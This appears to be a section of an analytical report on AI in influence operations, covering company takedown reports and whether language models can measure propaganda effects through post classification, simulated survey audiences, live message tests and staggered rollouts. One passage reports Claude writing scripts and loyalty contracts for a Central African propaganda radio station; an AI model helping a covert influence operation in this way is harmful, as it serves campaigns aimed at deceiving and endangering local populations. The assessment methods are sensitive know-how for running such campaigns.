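Google can observe both how influence operators use its AI models and which channels they run on YouTube. Its January 2025 study of how state-backed groups used Gemini found that Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operations, mostly for research, drafting and translation. Google also regularly lists the YouTube channels it removes, including more than 7,700 linked to China in the second quarter of 2025. That count reflects Google's enforcement activity, and a channel with no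 viewers counts the same as one with a million.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 counted more than 200 instances in one month of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content, over twice the number a year earlier. The rise could reflect more AI content, better detection or both. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X were posting less over roughly the same period, so more AI content doesn't necessarily mean more propaganda. Like the Army's leaflet totals, Microsoft's count measures output.

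### How an operation gets into a report

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The reports therefore can't show how often AI-assisted campaigns succeed, but they can support claims that need only one good example. One agency with 8,913 articles and almost no readers shows that volume doesn't guarantee an audience, and one radio station shows that a working propaganda outlet can use AI.

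Early bans distort the success rate further. Suppose 50 campaigns use a company's models and one in ten would reach Category Four if left alone. The company bans 40 during planning, which prevents four of the five successes. The published record then has one success in 50, or 2%, but the rate would have been 10% without the bans.

Other pressures have the opposite effect, because successful operations attract attention. Anthropic began its Central African investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which was already studying the radio station. Outside researchers are unlikely to send a tip about a campaign that nobody read.

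The companies also have reputations to protect. A developer wants to appear vigilant, which favours dramatic cases, and wants its product to appear safe, which favours cases where the model added little or refused. Both reports mention refusals. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When asked to name real people as militants so that the Central African security forces might act against them, Claude refused, but it still wrote the radio station's scripts and loyalty contracts.

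Sometimes the company reporting a campaign is also its target. The Chinese groups in the June report had blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI called the leak story entirely false. It acknowledged that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion, but said it published the report because of the threat to American AI infrastructure, in which it has a stake. The facts may all be correct, but OpenAI might not have published a separate report on a campaign about something else with equally few readers.

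Operators who run open models on their own machines, like those behind the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns, don't appear in these records unless a platform or a government catches them. Several operators in the table used VPNs to reach ChatGPT or Claude from countries where the companies block access, so hosted models must still have had some attraction. But careful operators are the most likely to leave hosted models over time. The reports also contain little evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic found no influence operation that used its most powerful classes, Fable and Mythos, and the first of these to go on general sale came out only in June 2026.

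The largest gap in AI companies' takedown reports is that they have no comparison group. Every operation they cover used AI, so they can't show how similar operators do without it, and uplift is the difference AI makes to their results. Social media platforms remove operations of both kinds, so Meta could sort its removals by whether the operators used AI and publish the follower counts for each group. That would provide a first comparison, though the groups would differ in other ways, since better-funded operators might adopt AI sooner.

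Outsiders are less able to do this work themselves than they used to be. Twitter used to publish archives of the accounts it removed, and Eady and colleagues needed its list of Russian accounts to study the 2016 campaign. The company, now X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics used to track how public posts spread. Stanford's Internet Observatory, which worked on *Unheard Voice*, lost most of its staff the same year. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU, so it would be little help in studying a radio audience in Bangui or a school in Lima.

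## Whether AI can measure the effect

Language models can analyse text as well as write it. An analyst who speaks no Tagalog can have a model summarise a week of Philippine radio, and a planner can ask a model to play a farmer and react to a leaflet. If operators' main problem has been not knowing what worked, these uses could matter more than cheaper text. Evaluation also has more room to improve than writing does. Most of the American programmes in Afghanistan and Iraq did so little of it that even a mediocre system might be a large gain.

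RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, published in July 2025, makes part of this case. According to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*, the researchers interviewed 18 experts from the Defense Department, industry and government research bodies, and held a workshop with 24 people from the department's influence organisations. RAND sorts the work that AI could help with into three groups of tasks, which it takes from the Joint Chiefs' 2022 manual:

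- **Understanding the information environment**, including who matters in it and how they might behave.
- **Supporting decisions**, which covers planning operations, drafting products and testing messages.
- **Leveraging information**, which covers broadcasting the messages and assessing whether they had the intended effect.

Evaluation therefore appears both before and after release. RAND expects generative AI to "dramatically improve" analysis, planning and assessment, but calls it "a tool, not the answer" and doesn't claim that assessment would gain the most. Its evidence comes from experts and practitioners who described what they wanted from the software. RAND did not test whether units that used it judged their campaigns more accurately.

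### Reading at scale

The simplest use is classification. Staff give a model a post, a broadcast transcript or an interview, along with a question such as "Does the speaker approve of the local police?" and a list of permitted answers. The model answers for every text, and the staff count the answers. *AI In Precision Persuasion*, from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre linked to NATO, describes related uses, including sorting accounts into audience segments and targeted sentiment analysis, which identifies how a writer feels about a named thing. That matters because a post mourning a dead soldier is gloomy but may be entirely loyal to the army.

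A model could read every interview a unit has recorded, in several languages, and apply the same question to each, which human staffs in Afghanistan rarely managed to do.

The trouble is that a small error rate can swamp a small change. The share of texts that a model reports as hostile is:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose a model catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

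| Invented case | Posts that are truly hostile | False alarm rate | Share the model reports as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 5% | 10% | 14.0% |
| After, with the same error rates | 4% | 10% | 13.2% |
| After, with slightly more false alarms | 4% | 11% | 14.2% |

In every row, about two thirds or more of the flagged posts were flagged by mistake. This does limited harm if the error rates stay constant, because the reported share still falls when hostility falls. In the bottom row, the error rates changed, and the reported share rose slightly even though hostility fell by a fifth. Error rates can easily drift like this because a campaign changes how people talk. If villagers start quoting insurgent slogans to mock them, for example, a model may count the mockery as support.

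People who speak the language can fix this by checking a random sample of posts from each period. But detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 hand-checked posts per period, by the sample-size rule for surveys. Reading at scale is therefore good for finding large shifts and showing what people are talking about, but poor for confirming the one-point changes that most campaigns could hope for.

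AI also can't supply data that nobody collected. RAND's *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace* describes Army units buying separate feeds and tools for reading public information, with no single office in charge. *Measuring Information Effects* (Bragg, 2021), the write-up of NSI's workshop for the Joint Staff, notes that social media measures are unlikely to be reliable where few people use the internet. The workshop also warned that forcing human behaviour into elaborate tools gives "a false sense of rigor and precision". A dashboard that reports hostility at 14.2% would be an example.

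### Simulated audiences

A simulated audience is a language model answering as the members of a group might. A planner writes a profile for each imaginary person, such as a married 40-year-old shopkeeper who is wary of the police, shows a message to half of the profiles, and asks all of them the same question. The difference between the two halves' answers is the predicted effect. Researchers call these profiles "silicon samples". The test costs very little, and nobody in the target area learns about it.

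The SOCOM wish list that Biddle described included simulations of this kind. RAND's full report, as quoted in The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025), mentions a chatbot connected to public information that would stand in for a target audience.

Using language models to simulate survey respondents became popular in 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic backstories and reproduced the spread of answers in a US election survey, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026). Predicting how a message changes opinion is harder than describing existing opinion. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested this by having GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real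 effects at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. By then it covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model's accuracy did not come simply from memorized results.

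A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects in roughly the right order, but not that it gets their size right. A model that always predicted exactly twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. A planner can still use such predictions to choose between two leaflets, but not to decide whether leaflets are worth the money.

Even the ranking is probably less useful to a planner than the 0.85 correlation suggests. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and ranking ten leaflets about the same telephone line should be harder than telling a strong message on one subject from a weak message on another. Megastudies, which test many interventions in a single trial, are closer to the planner's task. Correlations across 15 megastudies were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The 2024 results were also weak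 for field experiments, in which people go about their ordinary lives, and for differences between ethnic groups or between men and women, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, come closer to military subjects. They had GPT-4o play the participants in three experiments on why people make hawkish choices. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Some participants decided alone, and others decided in groups or advised a leader. The model matched the individual results in all three experiments and got the direction right in five of six group comparisons. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about one time in nine, and psychologists have written about these biases for decades, so the model had plenty of text about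 them to learn from. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which ideas to test on people, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Predicting what people do

Doctrine asks for changes in behaviour, and simulations seem to be worst at predicting those. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries took part in a test of 11 climate messages. Three AI models simulated each participant. Individual answers were about as close to the real ones as those from ordinary regression. But the models missed the *effects* of the messages by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the regressions. (The regressions had human answers to learn from, which a planner in a new district would lack.)

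The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11. Among one model's simulated participants, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. The model's output apparently reflected an assumption that people who agree will act. A planner relying on the model would expect any leaflet that changed minds to bring in telephone calls, but the petition experiments in Britain called that assumption into question.

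The models were small and cheap, and newer ones may make smaller errors. A second finding is more likely to hold for newer models. Li and Ji chose among prompts as a planner with no trial results would have to, by keeping the one that gave the most realistic answers from simulated people who had seen no message. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error on actions rose from 8 points to 44. So a simulated population can answer much like the real one and still poorly predict what a message will do.

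*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is really an observational study. The paper tests this by putting a leading statement in front of a question and then checking the simulated person's party, race and income. If those shift along with the statement, the groups with and without it are no longer the same kind of people, so comparing them doesn't isolate the statement's effect.

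### Where the data run out

Simulation works best for populations that pollsters already know well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, but a plain statistical model scored 76.8%, so AI added only 7.5 points, even in one of the most heavily surveyed parts of the world.

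Americans are surveyed at least as much, and the results for them are discouraging. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer sells polls of real people and so benefits from this result, but Pew's findings are similar.

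Outside the West, accuracy tends to fall further. *Synthetic social data* (2025) summarises work with the World Values Survey in which ChatGPT was more accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed countries than for others. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an automated pipeline that asked GPT-4 to pick the outcomes of 319 published field experiments. It was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies in non-Western settings. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that in Singapore, one earlier team's simulations were most accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

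The best counter-example is *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), a study of 125 countries in which Claude estimated, to within about 5 points, how willing people think their compatriots are to pay for climate action. But Claude relied heavily on survey data about how willing those compatriots actually were, and it did best in wealthy, well-connected countries. The researchers suggest saving real surveys for places where information is scarce, but those are the places where the military would most like to avoid surveys.

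Part of the reason is that models have too little material to learn from. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of opinion in Asia, identifies the scarcity of large, good surveys outside the West as a central difficulty. Where models lack detail, they give generic answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports this even for Europe, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the questions it tested, models gave the same opinion whatever kind of person they were simulating. A planner in Helmand who needs to know how a Pashtun farmer differs from a Pashtun shopkeeper would probably get much the same answers for both.

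Better data would help, but a unit that could collect it would have little reason left to simulate. One of the most impressive results, by Park and colleagues, rests on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, simulated versions of these people reproduced their survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. A unit that could interview a thousand villagers for two hours each could test the leaflet on them directly.

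War makes this harder. The tests above mostly concern people at peace answering questions about settled subjects. In a war, an air strike can change opinion in a district overnight, long after a model's training data ended. The larger errors that Morris and colleagues found on newer questions are a mild version of this problem. People in a war may also hide what they think from interviewers, so the survey answers a model might have learned from may not reflect their real views.

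### Comparing messages on live audiences

The third use still tests messages on real people. Suppose a health ministry has ten versions of an advert for a vaccination hotline. It shows each version to a random group and counts the calls, perhaps by giving each version its own phone number. Then it drops the weak versions and repeats the test. Advertisers did this long before language models. AI makes the versions cheaper to write and the replies quicker to read.

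Online responses are cheap enough to collect in the large samples that are impractical for surveys. Detecting the difference between a message that 1.2% of viewers respond to and one that 1% respond to takes about 44,000 views of each. At the 5 cents per view that Chen and colleagues paid on YouTube, that costs about $2,200 per message, far less than interviewing 44,000 people in a war zone.

The winning version's lead in this comparison will probably be partly luck, so the ministry should test it again on new people. Advertising systems also tend to show each advert to the people who seem most likely to respond, so two versions may reach different kinds of people, which undoes the randomisation. The ministry has the advantage of seeking telephone calls, which it can count, while a covert operator would often have only clicks to go on, as the Doppelgänger team did.

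Simulation and live testing work better together than apart. A model can weed out the weakest drafts beforehand, and its predictions can also sharpen the live result. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, set out methods for adding predictions to an experiment without letting a biased model distort the answer. In the simplest version, a model predicts each participant's response, and the researchers analyse how far the real responses depart from the predictions. The gain is roughly:

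equivalent sample = actual sample / (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and real responses for individuals. At 0.3, which would be a modest correlation, an experiment with 10,000 people is as precise as one with about 11,000 people and no predictions. At 0.5, it is as precise as one with about 13,300. The 0.85 from Hewitt and colleagues doesn't belong in this formula because it is a correlation between average effects across experiments. Using predictions this way safely reduces the number of people an experiment needs, since random assignment still establishes cause. But this helps operators who are already running experiments, and few military operators were.

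### What stays out of sight

Software that reads a million posts can show that opinion changed, but not why. Colonel Mushtare's command already had such software. A better version would not have settled whether the Taiwan crisis had overshadowed the command's exercise, because the staff had no comparable audience that had missed the exercise.

Many of the acts that matter also leave no trace online, such as a villager's decision not to plant a bomb. Air University's *Operational Assessment and Reflections in the Information Environment*, a list of research questions from two US Air Force units, calls this problem "proving the negative" and asks how anyone could verify that an influence campaign stopped an adversary from acting.

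Some online posts are also machine-made, sometimes by the operator being assessed. If 30% of 10,000 posts on a subject favour the government and its contractor adds 1,000 favourable posts from fake accounts, the share rises to 36% without anyone having changed their mind. A model that reads every post will show a six-point gain. Fake responses can distort surveys too. The Pew Research Center describes a hypothetical case in which someone uses five AI bots to take 200 paid surveys a day and earns $30,000 a month. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that no single method reliably removes such respondents. Panels that recruit their members at random are much safer, but hard to set up in a country at war.

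Automation also doesn't stop people with a stake in the result from influencing it. The WebOps scorers said a manager had pressed them to find progress. When a model does the scoring, someone still chooses the model and writes its instructions. Li and Ji's results show how much that choice can matter, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats it as a danger to social science in general. An auditor could not easily spot a contractor who tried a dozen prompts and reported the most flattering result. The company behind the Malaysian campaign even gave its clients a dashboard that could count artificial views. According to RAND, the Pentagon has no standard criteria for judging generative AI tools and its buyers have limited technical expertise, so they are poorly placed to notice such manipulation.

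### Staggered release

An easy way to supply the missing comparison group is to start the campaign in one district after another, in random order. Every district eventually gets the campaign, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

Suppose staff randomly divide 24 districts into three groups of eight for the roadside bomb campaign. They measure a baseline in the first quarter, then start the broadcasts in one more group each quarter.

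| Confirmed reports per district (invented) | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, broadcasts from quarter 2 | 20 | 32 | 29 | 34 |
| Group B, broadcasts from quarter 3 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 35 |
| Group C, broadcasts from quarter 4 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 33 |

In quarter 2, reports rose by 12 in Group A and by an average of 4.5 in the groups still waiting for broadcasts, so the broadcasts seem to have added about 7.5. In quarter 3, reports rose by 9.5 in the groups with broadcasts and by 3 in Group C, a difference of 6.5. By the end of the year, every group was up by 14 reports, and about half of that rise came from something other than the broadcasts. A staff that had launched everywhere at once would have credited the radio with all of it. Chance would typically move each quarterly difference by about 3, and by more if districts vary for reasons of their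 own, so the estimate is rough but usable.

To stagger the launch, a commander has to hold back a message that might save lives, though a force with too few linguists or transmitters can't launch everywhere at once anyway. Broadcasts cross district borders, so the groups need some distance between them. Commanders also have to avoid sending extra patrols to districts where broadcasts have just begun, or at least record it when they do. Staggering doesn't work for a campaign aimed at one general.

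None of this requires AI, but AI could make it easier to run. Models could transcribe calls in several dialects, sort the tips, and supply predictions that reduce the number of districts needed. The outcome being measured would still happen offline, and a comparison group would already be in place.

Participants in Bragg's workshop, like Major Masick, wanted a separate assessment cell. If that cell used AI tools, it would need to fix the prompts, the model and the measure before the campaign starts, and keep the hand-checked texts away from the contractor. The participants proposed starting with a small pilot and suggested Africa, partly because mistakes there would attract less attention, which may be true but is a poor reason for choosing whom to experiment on.

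### What would count as uplift

AI provides an uplift in evaluation if an operator using it makes better choices than the same operator would have made with the best earlier methods, and the next round works better as a result. A faster dashboard alone is an uplift in output. To test for an uplift in evaluation, a command could give two teams the same drafts and background, but give only one team AI tools. Each team would choose a message, and the command would try both messages in randomly assigned districts. If the AI team's choices consistently brought in more reports, AI would have improved evaluation, and the gap would measure the improvement.

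RAND's summary contains no result of this kind, and neither do the takedown reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those reports do include operators using models to write up their own success, which is the opposite of what the test requires. The closest to a positive case is the scoring model from the British chatbot experiments, which made a small open model more persuasive. But those experiments measured persuasion by asking willing people ordinary survey questions, and the AI contributed by making good use of the answers.
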